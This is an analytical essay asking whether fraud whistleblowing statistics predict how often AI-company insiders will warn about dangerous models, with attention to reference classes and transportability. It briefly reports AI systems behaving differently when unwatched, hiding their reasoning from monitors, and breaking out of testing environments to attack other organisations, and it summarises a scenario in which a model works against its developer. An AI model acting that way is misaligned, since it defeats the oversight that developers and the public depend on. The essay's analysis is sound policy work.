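# Do Fraud-Reporting Rates Predict How Often Insiders Will Warn About Dangerous AI?

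## The question and the two arguments

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation. The best-known numbers on whistleblowing come from fraud, where employees are among the main sources of discovery. Some writers on AI policy now use those numbers to argue that if a company building advanced AI encounters something dangerous, someone on its staff will probably warn the public. The objection is that fraud is a crime that has victims and leaves records, while a danger from AI may involve no crime, victims or records.

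An accountant at a building firm might find eleven invoices from a supplier that does not exist, faked by someone in the firm who kept the money. The accountant would know that this is a crime and that the employer lost the money, and could print the invoices. Any other accountant who looked at them would agree.

Now suppose a researcher works at a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Her team is about to start using a new model inside the company to write code and run experiments. She tests whether the model behaves differently when it sees no sign of being watched, and the model fails. No law requires the test, and nobody has been harmed. A colleague thinks the test gives false alarms, and he may be right. How often will people in her position speak up, and does the record of people in the accountant's position help predict that?

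Tests that no law requires have been a little harder to find since September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also publish a report on each new model, but only has to do so before it makes the model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). So the researcher's test must be one that is in neither her employer's framework nor a formal risk assessment. Such a test seems easy enough to imagine, since researchers keep finding new things to test for in new models.

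Before California passed its law, Bullock and Arnold (2025) described a similar hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A routine internal evaluation shows that a model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could bypass, then misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether even this company had broken the law. The researcher's employer has not misstated its results, so her case is even less like the accountant's.

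### Insiders and what they can see

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of an organisation. At a frontier AI developer, insiders include the engineers who train the models, the safety researchers who test them, and the red-teamers who attack them to find out how they fail. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, describes some ways these people differ from a typical accountant. Many are not US citizens and hold visas that depend on the job. Much of their pay is equity. Using self-reported data, the guide puts median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in shares or similar equity. A safety researcher's job is to find problems, so it can be hard to say where ordinary work stops and whistleblowing starts.

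Outsiders know little of what insiders know unless the company discloses it. Developers know what went into a model's training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Developers chose or were required to publish most of what is publicly known about their practices. Employees disclose information only under exceptional circumstances, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

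The dependence has probably grown in 2026, because the strongest models are ones that the public cannot use. More than two dozen sources described the situation at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Both companies, these sources said, hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Independent researchers can at least probe a model that is on sale. If it never leaves the building, they have the company's word and whatever insiders choose to pass on. (An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility extends to its own use of models.)

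Older cases also suggest that insiders are the ones who expose wrongdoing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable ones, with cases running from 1978 to 2020. At least 90 percent worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. But the lists include only people whose reports had some effect. They can show who exposes wrongdoing, but not how many others saw the same thing and kept quiet, which is the number needed for a forecast about AI.

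### What counts as a warning

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "insiders will warn us" covers several quite different acts.

A danger signal is something observed inside an AI developer that suggests a risk of serious harm, such as a test result, an incident or a skipped safeguard. Two OpenAI employees came across one in 2026. They thought nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing.

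An internal report goes to someone inside the organisation who could act on it. The two employees made one by emailing top executives. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republishes a New York Times story. Months after the emails, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI responded to the story by saying that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to 杨's Chinese summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

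Reports of this kind may be fairly common. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken worries about lax security to OpenAI's leaders and board, and that some began raising them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The public learned the details in November 2026.

External disclosure means telling someone outside the organisation. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* divides outside recipients into government bodies and everyone else, usually the press. As an example of disclosure to government, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, lists a technology worker who went to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate about an image generator that produced violent and sexualised pictures. Product safety updates followed.

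Whistleblowers often report internally first and go to outsiders later. Half of those whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report internally, and at least 83 percent made their last one to an outside party.

A general warning is an insider's public statement of opinion that the technology or the company is dangerous. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, gave one when he quit and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (covered in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). A specific disclosure gives outsiders a non-public fact about a particular model, incident or decision. The two OpenAI employees made one when they told The New York Times, which had seen their emails, that no new security measures had followed those emails.

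Some cases fall in between. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. This is a non-public factual claim, but it comes without a model name or a date.

Fraud statistics count the equivalent of specific disclosures. They include an accountant who points to eleven false invoices, but not one who writes an essay about corruption in the building trade. A fair comparison should therefore exclude general warnings about AI. Timing also matters, because the OpenAI employees reported internally months before the attacks and the specific disclosure came out afterwards. Whether their case is a success for insider warning depends on whether one counts the internal report or the later disclosure.

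### The optimistic argument

Written out as premises, the case for expecting warnings goes like this:

1. Employees expose a large part of fraud.
2. Frontier AI developers also have employees who can see what outsiders cannot.
3. Employees expose fraud mainly because they are in a position to see it, so employees who are in a position to see a danger from AI will behave in much the same way.
4. So insiders will often expose dangers from AI too.

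Ganz and Koch come closest to stating it. They write that whistleblower protections surface 40 percent of fraud in other industries, and that these protections matter particularly in AI, where employees can detect risks far better than a regulator could. They take the figure from Katyal (2018), *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which also argues that intellectual property law keeps much of the crucial information about AI systems from the public, and that whistleblowing has worked well in other settings where one side knows much more than the other. Bullock and Arnold reason similarly from securities regulation, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012 despite the field's many rules and auditors. They expect insiders to be a key source of information about AI no matter how good the government's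 other sources get.

The argument claims more than these writers do, because none of them states premise 3, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They are arguing for legal protection, and a confident forecast that warnings will come without it would undercut their case.

A version of its conclusion appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional developer called OpenBrain. Safety researchers there circulate a memo arguing that the company's best model is working against it, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The scenario covers the leak in one sentence and doesn't explain why this person spoke when others had not. It also describes two things that could have prevented the leak. Months earlier, OpenBrain had pushed out employees sympathetic to AI safety for fear that they would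 blow the whistle, and some colleagues of the concerned researchers respond to their warnings by saying the evidence is inconclusive.

### The disanalogy argument

The objection grants that employees expose fraud and that AI insiders see a great deal. It goes after premise 3:

5. Whether an employee reports something depends heavily on four features: the conduct is illegal, it has identifiable victims, the evidence is clear, and competent people agree on what the evidence means.
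6. Danger signals at AI developers often lack some or all of these.
7. So insiders will warn about dangers from AI less often than the fraud figures suggest.

Much of the support for premise 6 comes from people who want more AI whistleblowing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. AI company employees had already made this complaint in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn". AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* describes accounting fraud and bribery as more clear-cut than safety concerns and easier to identify independently, and expects insiders to discuss most concerns within the company first. Beri and Baker point out that even where AI rules exist, an employee may struggle to tell whether anyone has broken them. The insiders who spoke to Mills also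 disagreed with one another. Some thought that researchers could work out how to control the strongest models, and others thought that the companies should stop training new ones.

Premise 5 is harder to support. Reported frauds tend to have all four features, but that alone cannot show that the features cause the reporting. An accountant might report the invoices because they are illegal, because she is angry, or because reporting is easy, and we cannot tell which by looking only at cases that share the same features. Beri and Baker's cases offer some evidence from outside fraud. Safety violations make up 20 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for fraud, and at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted at least partly on moral grounds. A person moved by conscience might care less about what the statute says. But a safety violation usually breaks a rule too, and the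 sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent.

Both conclusions can be true. If insiders exposed a fifth of the serious dangers at AI developers, someone could reasonably call that "often" even though it would be lower than the fraud figures.

Premise 1 depends on what the fraud figures count and what total the "large part" is a part of, so that question comes first. Judging premise 3 requires a general rule for when a rate found in one group of cases holds in another. Premises 5 and 6 can be examined together, one feature at a time, starting with illegality, then victims, then clear evidence and expert agreement. A feature counts against the optimist only if it raises reporting and AI dangers lack it. The step from 6 to 7 also assumes that no other difference makes AI warnings more common, so the report must also consider differences that could. Past cases in which companies knew about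 lawful or disputed hazards offer a check on premise 5 from outside fraud. The record of insiders at AI developers bears on premise 2 and is the most direct evidence on the two conclusions.

### Rarer per what?

"Less often" in the disanalogy argument can mean less often per person, per danger or per year, and warnings can be rarer by one of these measures but more common by another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one accountant sees a fraud and has a 30 percent chance of reporting it to an outsider, while 50 people at an AI developer see the same failed test and each has a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider. Per person, the AI staff are fifteen times less likely to speak. But if each of them decides independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, so per danger, an outside warning is more than twice as likely for the failed test as for the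 fraud.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that the 50 people act independently. But people who work together share their doubts. If the whole team decides that the test gives false alarms, all 50 will stay silent, and the figure could fall most of the way back to 2 percent.

The number of disclosures per year depends on how many dangers there are to report. A firm with one fraud every three years, each with a 30 percent chance of disclosure, averages one disclosure a decade. A developer whose staff notice twenty danger signals a year, one in ten of which reaches an outsider, produces two disclosures a year. Newspaper readers would conclude that AI insiders constantly speak out, even though 90 percent of the danger signals stayed inside the company. Someone who wants to know whether the public would hear about a particular dangerous model needs the rate per danger.

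## What fraud-reporting statistics measure

The optimistic argument assumes that employees expose a large share of fraud. Its defenders usually cite a percentage, commonly 40-odd percent, but it is nearly always a share of detected frauds. It leaves out undetected frauds and the employees who saw a fraud and kept quiet. Researchers have tried to count those too, and the results look much less encouraging.

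### Four different rates

In a hypothetical year in the building trade, staff commit 200 frauds, and 80 of them come to light. Employees are the first to reveal 20 of those 80. Of the 200 frauds, 300 employees each see one. Ninety of these employees report what they saw, and three of the ninety tell someone outside their firm.

That one year yields four rates:

- **Detection probability**: of all the frauds committed, the fraction that ever come to light. Here it is 80 out of 200, or 40 percent.
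- **Detection share**: of the frauds that came to light, the fraction first revealed by a given source. For employees it is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent.
- **Observer reporting rate**: of the people who saw wrongdoing, the fraction who reported it. Here it is 90 out of 300, or 30 percent.
- **External disclosure rate**: of the people who saw wrongdoing, the fraction who told someone outside the organisation. Here it is 3 out of 300, or 1 percent.

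(Ninety reports exposed only 20 frauds because several people reported the same fraud, some reports came after an auditor had already found it, and managers ignored others.)

The 40 percent and 1 percent figures both describe the same year correctly, though the first supports optimism and the second pessimism. The observer reporting rate and the external disclosure rate are the most relevant to the researcher with the failed test, because she is in the position of one of the 300 witnesses. People arguing about AI, however, quote a detection share.

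### Occupational fraud

The best-known detection share comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It studies occupational fraud, meaning fraud by staff or managers against their employer. The eleven false invoices are a typical example.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is based on an online survey of ACFE members. Each respondent described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. Nine in ten of these cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and 6 percent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000.

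Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. Employee tips therefore revealed roughly 24 percent of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 0.24).

People often report the share of fraud cases detected by tips as if all the tips came from employees, when they should first multiply it by the fraction of tips that did. For example, the accounting firm Brady Ware states in *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026) that "Employee tips detect 43% of cases", but that figure also includes tips from customers, suppliers and competitors.

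The true figure could be somewhat above 24 percent, because 14 percent of tips were anonymous and some of those surely came from employees. If all of them did, and no examiner had also ticked "employee" for those tips, employees would account for at most 69 percent of tips and 30 percent of frauds. The share of frauds detected through employee tips has been fairly steady. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reported that 43 percent of frauds were detected by tips and 52 percent of tips came from employees, which works out at 22 percent of frauds.

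How the survey selects cases matters more than the arithmetic. It includes a case only if someone had called an examiner, the investigation had finished, and the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. Thefts that a manager settled quietly or that nobody noticed are therefore missing. The ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent all occupational fraud.

The 24 percent figure is too low if "employees expose fraud" includes internal auditors and the managers who review the books, who are usually employees too. They found another 28 percent of the frauds, which brings the total to about half. The ACFE doesn't count them as sources of tips because finding fraud is part of their job. A safety researcher at an AI developer is also employed to find problems, so it isn't obvious which row of the ACFE's chart she belongs in. When she runs a test and the model fails, she is doing what an internal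 auditor does. If her managers then shelve the result and she takes it to someone else, she is more like a tipster.

### Where the 40 percent comes from

Ganz and Koch compare the 40 percent figure they took from Katyal with only 16.5 percent for internal audits. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal wrote that employee tips accounted for nearly 40 percent of initial fraud detections, internal audits for 16.5 percent, and management review for 13.4 percent. Her footnote cites a February 2017 San Francisco Chronicle article about a federal law that might encourage corporate whistleblowers.

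The numbers almost certainly came from the ACFE, whose *2016 Report to the Nations* (2016) put tips at 39.1 percent of detections, internal audit at 16.5 percent and management review at 13.4 percent. Another study is very unlikely to have produced the same set.

But the ACFE's 39.1 percent covered tips from anybody. Employees supplied 51.5 percent of those tips, so employee tips revealed about 20 percent of the frauds. By the time the figure appeared in Katyal's article, it was described as tips from employees, which about doubled their share. Ganz and Koch then credited whistleblower protections. The ACFE counted tips whether or not the law protected the tipster, so its figure can't show how many would have come in without protection.

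This weakens the case for protecting whistleblowers only moderately, since employee tips still ranked above internal audit in 2016, at 20 percent to 16.5 percent. It is a bigger problem for forecasting warnings from AI insiders, because the starting number was twice as high as it should have been, even before considering whether it applies to AI.

### Securities fraud

Stealing from an employer is rather different from what people fear at AI developers, which is mostly decisions by the company's own leaders. Securities fraud is closer, because the people who deceive investors are usually the company's executives.

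The standard study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in The Journal of Finance in 2010), which tried to identify who first exposed each large American corporate fraud between 1996 and 2004. The three economists started with 2,171 class-action suits by shareholders. They reasoned that law firms sue after almost any bad news that moves a share price, so a significant fraud would rarely escape a suit. Limiting the sample to US companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501 cases. They then excluded cases about outside parties such as underwriters. To remove frivolous suits, they also excluded those that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million, and 14 cases in which the company seemed to have settled only to avoid publicity. That left 216 cases. Nearly all of these ended in settlements without an admission of guilt, so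 they are strictly speaking alleged frauds.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who started the process that exposed the fraud. Often it was not the person newspapers called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember, who came later.

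In about 30 percent of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees were the most common source in the other 152 cases, but they revealed only 17 percent of them. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10.5 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. Employees revealed about 12 percent of all 216 cases. An earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), put employees at 19 percent of cases, using a sample of 230 frauds, according to the NBER's summary (2007).

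All of these figures may be a little low, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists who got the credit.

The share of frauds that employees revealed also depended on financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. This matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare, where employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, against 14 percent elsewhere. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

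Dyck and colleagues checked some other explanations. Regulated industries in general did not have more employee whistleblowers. Industries with flatter hierarchies did, but controlling for that hardly changed the healthcare result. The rewards also did not seem to attract baseless suits, which were rarer in healthcare than in other industries. The main weakness is the small sample. Judging by the percentages, only about 20 of the 152 cases came from healthcare, so the 41 percent figure would have been very different if three or four employees had acted differently. Still, a gap this wide is a reason to doubt that employees expose fraud at any single rate.

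### Why a detection share can't show how many witnesses speak

Two hypothetical countries each have 1,000 frauds. In both, 300 of the frauds each have exactly one employee witness, and the other 700 have no witnesses. All tips come from the employee witnesses.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds committed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds with an employee witness | 300 | 300 |
| Witnesses who speak | 15 (5%) | 270 (90%) |
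| Frauds found in other ways | 20 | 358 |
| Frauds that come to light | 35 | 628 |
| Detection share of tips | 43% | 43% |

The ACFE's figure of 43 percent is the share of fraud discoveries that came from people speaking up, not the share of people who speak up when they know of fraud. The same figure could occur where almost everyone keeps quiet but auditors find very little, where nearly everyone speaks up and auditors are excellent, or anywhere in between. A high detection share for employees may only mean that other ways of detecting fraud are weak.

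This could make detection shares especially misleading for AI. Outsiders have little access to unreleased models, so insiders might well account for 90 percent of the dangers that become public even if 99 out of 100 insiders who saw a danger said nothing.

Something similar happened in the real data on securities fraud. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which among many other things protected employees who report fraud at listed companies. The employees' share then fell from 18 to 13 percent, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that the protections had not brought more employees forward. But over the same period the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent. When auditors take a bigger part of the total, everyone else's part has to shrink. If employees had kept their old proportion of the non-auditor cases, their share would have dropped to about 14.6 percent anyway. So most of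 the fall may reflect better auditing, and employees may have been speaking up about as often as before. (Either way, it is hard to find support here for the idea that legal protection surfaces 40 percent of fraud.)

Detection shares also don't measure how early someone reported the fraud. The typical fraud in the ACFE's 2026 data ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and 5 percent ran for more than five years. An employee's report in the sixth year counts the same as one in the first week. That may be tolerable when the harm is a stolen $104,000, but a warning about a dangerous AI model is much less useful after the model has done the damage.

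### What witnesses do

To measure how often witnesses report wrongdoing, researchers have to ask people who saw it, including those who told nobody. In 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board, a US agency that hears appeals from federal employees, invited 71,970 federal employees to take such a survey. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) gives a response rate of 58 percent.

The board asked respondents whether, in the past 12 months, they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Of these, 11.1 percent, or roughly 4,600 people, said yes.

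Thirty-five percent of the witnesses said that they did not report the activity, and the board wrote that a strong majority told someone. But that includes telling co-workers (35.9 percent) and family or friends (20.5 percent), who mostly can't do anything about the activity. A third of the witnesses (33.4 percent) told their immediate supervisor, and 19.9 percent told a higher-level one. Because people could tick several boxes, the share who told anyone with power to act could be anywhere from a third to nearly two thirds.

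Far fewer witnesses reported externally. Only 0.6 percent (fewer than 30 people) told the news media, and 1.8 percent told Congress. Adding law enforcement, outside advocacy groups and two federal watchdogs (the Office of Special Counsel and the Government Accountability Office) brings the total to at most 6.2 percent, even if nobody told more than one of these.

The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to fraud. Most of what people had seen was waste. A badly managed programme was the most serious problem for 39 percent, while theft and bribery together made up about 5 percent. People may also remember themselves as braver than they were, which would inflate the reporting rate. Those who had lost their jobs for speaking out would normally be missing from the sample, which would lower it. The board warns that margins of error reach five percentage points for small subgroups. Even so,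 its 1992 survey had similar results, with 39.8 percent not reporting and 0.2 percent telling the media.

### Who hears the tip

The ACFE data also suggest that most reports stay inside the organization. In 2016, whistleblowers most often went first to a direct supervisor (20.6 percent) or an executive (18 percent). Only 7.4 percent went first to law enforcement or a regulator. Direct supervisors were again the most common choice in 2026, at 32 percent.

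The public learns even less. In the 2026 survey, examiners said that management was told of the fraud after its discovery in 64 percent of cases, law enforcement in 27 percent and the media in 1 percent. So even if employees had made all of those media reports, they would have told the press about only one fraud in a hundred. Among organisations that did not refer a case to law enforcement, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

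In most occupational fraud, employees don't need to go public, because the employer is the one losing money and will usually want to stop the thief. Someone who tells a supervisor about false invoices and sees the culprit dismissed has no reason to tell a journalist too. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that employees are too timid to go public.

When the suspected fraudster was an executive or in upper management, 20.4 percent of whistleblowers in the 2016 data went first to law enforcement or a regulator, nearly three times the overall rate. The ACFE suggests that they feared retaliation from executives. Complaints at AI developers are often about leadership's decisions, so this subgroup is probably a better guide than the average. However, the figure still measures disclosure to officials, who may not share what they hear.

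For AI, the most useful statistic would be how often people go outside the company after their employer has heard about a problem and done nothing. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were in that position when they spoke to The New York Times. The figures from the ACFE and the board combine such people with those whose managers dealt with the problem, so they probably understate how often a frustrated insider goes public.

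### Frauds that nobody finds

Every detection share leaves out undetected fraud. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Enron's auditor to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

When Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors at once. Those auditors had good reason to check the old books with suspicion, as did investors, regulators and journalists. Former Andersen clients therefore faced much closer scrutiny than other companies did, largely regardless of whether any particular client was honest.

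Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tough inspection uncovers old frauds at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny uncovers them at 3 of every 100 similar companies. If both groups cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught only a third of the frauds that the tough inspection would have caught. The tough inspection must have missed some too, so the true detection probability of ordinary scrutiny is below one third.

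The estimate for real companies was also about one third. The economists calculated that in an average year roughly 10 percent of large listed US companies were committing securities fraud.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. This may not hold, since Dyck and colleagues had noted in their earlier paper that Andersen's audits were getting worse before Enron. If lax auditing attracted dishonest clients or encouraged fraud, the method would overstate how much fraud stays hidden at other companies.

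Employees first revealed 12 percent of the large securities frauds that came to light, or 17 percent excluding those that companies revealed themselves. If the estimate that about a third of frauds come to light is roughly right, employees may have been the first to expose 4 to 6 percent of all securities frauds at large American companies, or about one in 20. This figure is crude because the two papers do not count exactly the same frauds, and it misses cases in which an employee's internal report stopped a fraud before the public heard of it. But it is the closest figure in the fraud literature to a rate of warnings per danger, and it is about a tenth of the 40 percent cited in AI policy.

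Dyck and colleagues thought that few frauds, if any, could happen without several employees knowing, and that most of those employees were not accomplices, so ignorance explains little of the silence. Of the employees who spoke up and were publicly named, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The economists were more surprised that any employees talked than that most kept quiet.

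## When a rate can be carried from one setting to another

Suppose employees do expose about one in 20 securities frauds at large American companies. To apply that rate to AI, a forecaster has to treat the researcher with the failed test as a member of the group the rate is based on, employees who know their company is deceiving investors. But she also belongs to many other groups, which have different rates.

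### One case, many classes

A base rate is how often something happens in a defined group of past cases, and that group is its reference class. Suppose an accountant discovers that the firm's finance director is behind eleven false invoices, and we want to estimate how likely the accountant is to go first to the police or a regulator. In the ACFE's 2016 figures, 7.4 percent of whistleblowers in general did so, compared with 20.4 percent of those reporting an executive or upper manager. Each percentage is correct for its group, and the accountant belongs to both groups.

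Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on which classification we use. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that all the main accounts of probability have a version of this problem, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, though people usually associate it with defining probability as a frequency. So a forecaster who calls her number a hunch still has to decide which past cases should inform it.

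Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its classic statement, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That favours 20.4 percent for the accountant. But narrowing the class further, to small building firms with a crooked finance director, may leave only four cases. Hardly any cases are recorded for the class that best fits the AI researcher, which is something like "people at frontier AI developers who saw a model fail a test that some colleagues distrust".

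Choosing the narrower class also doesn't work when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. For example, the researcher may own a lot of company stock and also distrust the company's leaders. Perhaps shareholders report less than average and people who distrust their leaders report more.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can check its classes against the records of a million drivers, but someone predicting what insiders will do at a handful of AI developers mostly has no such check and needs some other reason to prefer one class to another.

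### Which differences matter

The obvious reason to carry a rate from one setting to another is that the settings are similar. In the standard form of an argument from analogy, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Here the known likeness is that the accountant and the researcher both see what outsiders can't, and the further feature is that people in the accountant's position often report what they see.

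Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge such an argument, because most of them are irrelevant. The accountant and the researcher both have managers and email accounts, but one works with invoices and the other with computer chips. None of this helps predict who will speak up, so a critic could list fifty such differences without weakening the optimistic argument.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter tests in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature we want to infer, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The Stanford entry describes these tests as sensible but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because they attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, which shared twelve other properties with lightning.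 He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods, but his argument was still a good one.

Paul Bartha's version (2010) is looser and works better here. In the known case, there must be a clear connection, of any kind, between the shared features and the one being inferred. There must also be no critical difference between the cases, meaning that nothing the connection depends on is known to be missing from the new one.

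In the fraud case, the optimist's connection is premise 3. The critic's four features may be critical differences, but each one counts as one only if witnesses report less when it is absent.

A difference can even strengthen an analogy. The Stanford entry gives an example from astrobiology. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold makes life harder. Fraud also has features that hinder reporting. For instance, fraudsters try to hide what they do from their colleagues, while an AI company may circulate a worrying test result to a whole team. If so, that difference should make a warning more likely.

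We can use these considerations to judge whether an analogy deserves to be taken seriously, but not how far to adjust our estimate. Hesse had no theory of how much support an analogy gives, so we need some arithmetic to work that out.

### Reweighting the old rate

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give conditions for carrying a result from one population to another. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at a given age in both cities, researchers can weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then add up the weighted results to get the average effect in New York.

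The same method gives a reporting rate for a new setting:

P*(report) = Σ P(report | z) × P*(z)

- z is a combination of features that affect reporting, such as "unlawful, with an identifiable victim".
- P(report | z) is the observer reporting rate in the old setting among witnesses whose case had those features.
- P*(z) is the fraction of witnesses in the new setting whose case has those features. The star marks the new setting.
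- Σ means that we do the multiplication for every possible combination of features and add up the results.

(Pearl and Bareinboim's own formula concerns the effect of a treatment. Without the treatment it becomes what demographers call standardisation, which is about a century old. Pearl and Bareinboim contributed a way to work out when it is legitimate.)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which legality is the only feature that matters. In a survey of ordinary firms, 800 witnesses saw something unlawful, and 240 of them (30 percent) reported it. Another 200 saw something harmful but lawful, and 20 of them (10 percent) reported it. The overall rate is 260 out of 1,000, or 26 percent. At AI developers, suppose that only 20 percent of witnesses see something unlawful and 80 percent see something lawful. Then:

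P*(report) = (0.30 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.14

The AI staff's reporting rate is 14 percent, so a forecaster who carried over the 26 percent would predict nearly double the true rate. The AI staff in this example are as brave as everyone else, but they report less because they more often see the kind of thing that people everywhere tend not to report.

### Leaving nothing important out of z

The 14 percent is right only if z includes every feature that affects reporting and differs between the settings. The equivalent requirement in medical research is that researchers must have measured everything that changes a treatment's effect and differs between the study and the population they care about (Degtiar and Rose, 2021, *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*). If AI staff also stand to lose far more money by speaking out, 30 percent and 10 percent are the wrong rates for them,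 and adjusting for legality alone won't correct the estimate.

Features that differ between the settings but don't affect reporting, such as invoices and computer chips, can stay out of z. This is Bartha's test in numerical form.

Measuring a stand-in for the important feature may not work either. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers don't know people's ages, so they sort them by language skill, which rises with age. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will usually differ in age, and they may respond differently to the treatment. Sorting cases by whether the conduct broke the employer's internal policy could cause a similar problem. A building firm's policy might mostly repeat the law, so nearly everyone who saw a breach would have seen a crime. An AI developer's policy might require many tests that no law mentions.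 Policy breaches at the two companies would then be quite different, and the reporting rate for one could be wrong for the other.

We can't tell from data alone which of these situations we are in. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same set of measurements can fit two causal stories that require different formulas, and they conclude that transportability "is a causal, not statistical notion". To choose between the formulas, we have to know, or at least argue, why witnesses report.

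Some features can't go into z. Degtiar and Rose point out that researchers can't adjust for hospital type when they apply a study of teaching hospitals to community clinics, because hospital type is what separates the two groups. Working at a frontier AI developer is the same kind of feature. No fraud study can show how much it matters by itself, so anyone who applies fraud data to AI has to argue that it makes no difference after accounting for things like pay, legality and evidence.

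### The lawful cases that fraud data don't contain

The formula also requires every value of z that occurs in the new setting to occur in the old data. Statisticians call this positivity or overlap. Where overlap is limited, estimation relies on extrapolation beyond the observed data, as *Anchors Away* (2026) says in a discussion of comparing medical treatments.

Fraud data fail this requirement badly. Fraud is illegal by definition, so a dataset of frauds has no lawful cases in it. (Some of the settled lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues counted may have involved no actual lawbreaking, but nobody knows which ones.) If the survey in the example above had covered only fraud, it would have given us the 30 percent and nothing else:

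P*(report) = (0.30 × 0.20) + (? × 0.80)

The unknown rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the answer could be anything from 6 to 86 percent. Data from a million more fraud cases would make the 30 percent estimate very precise, but wouldn't narrow that range.

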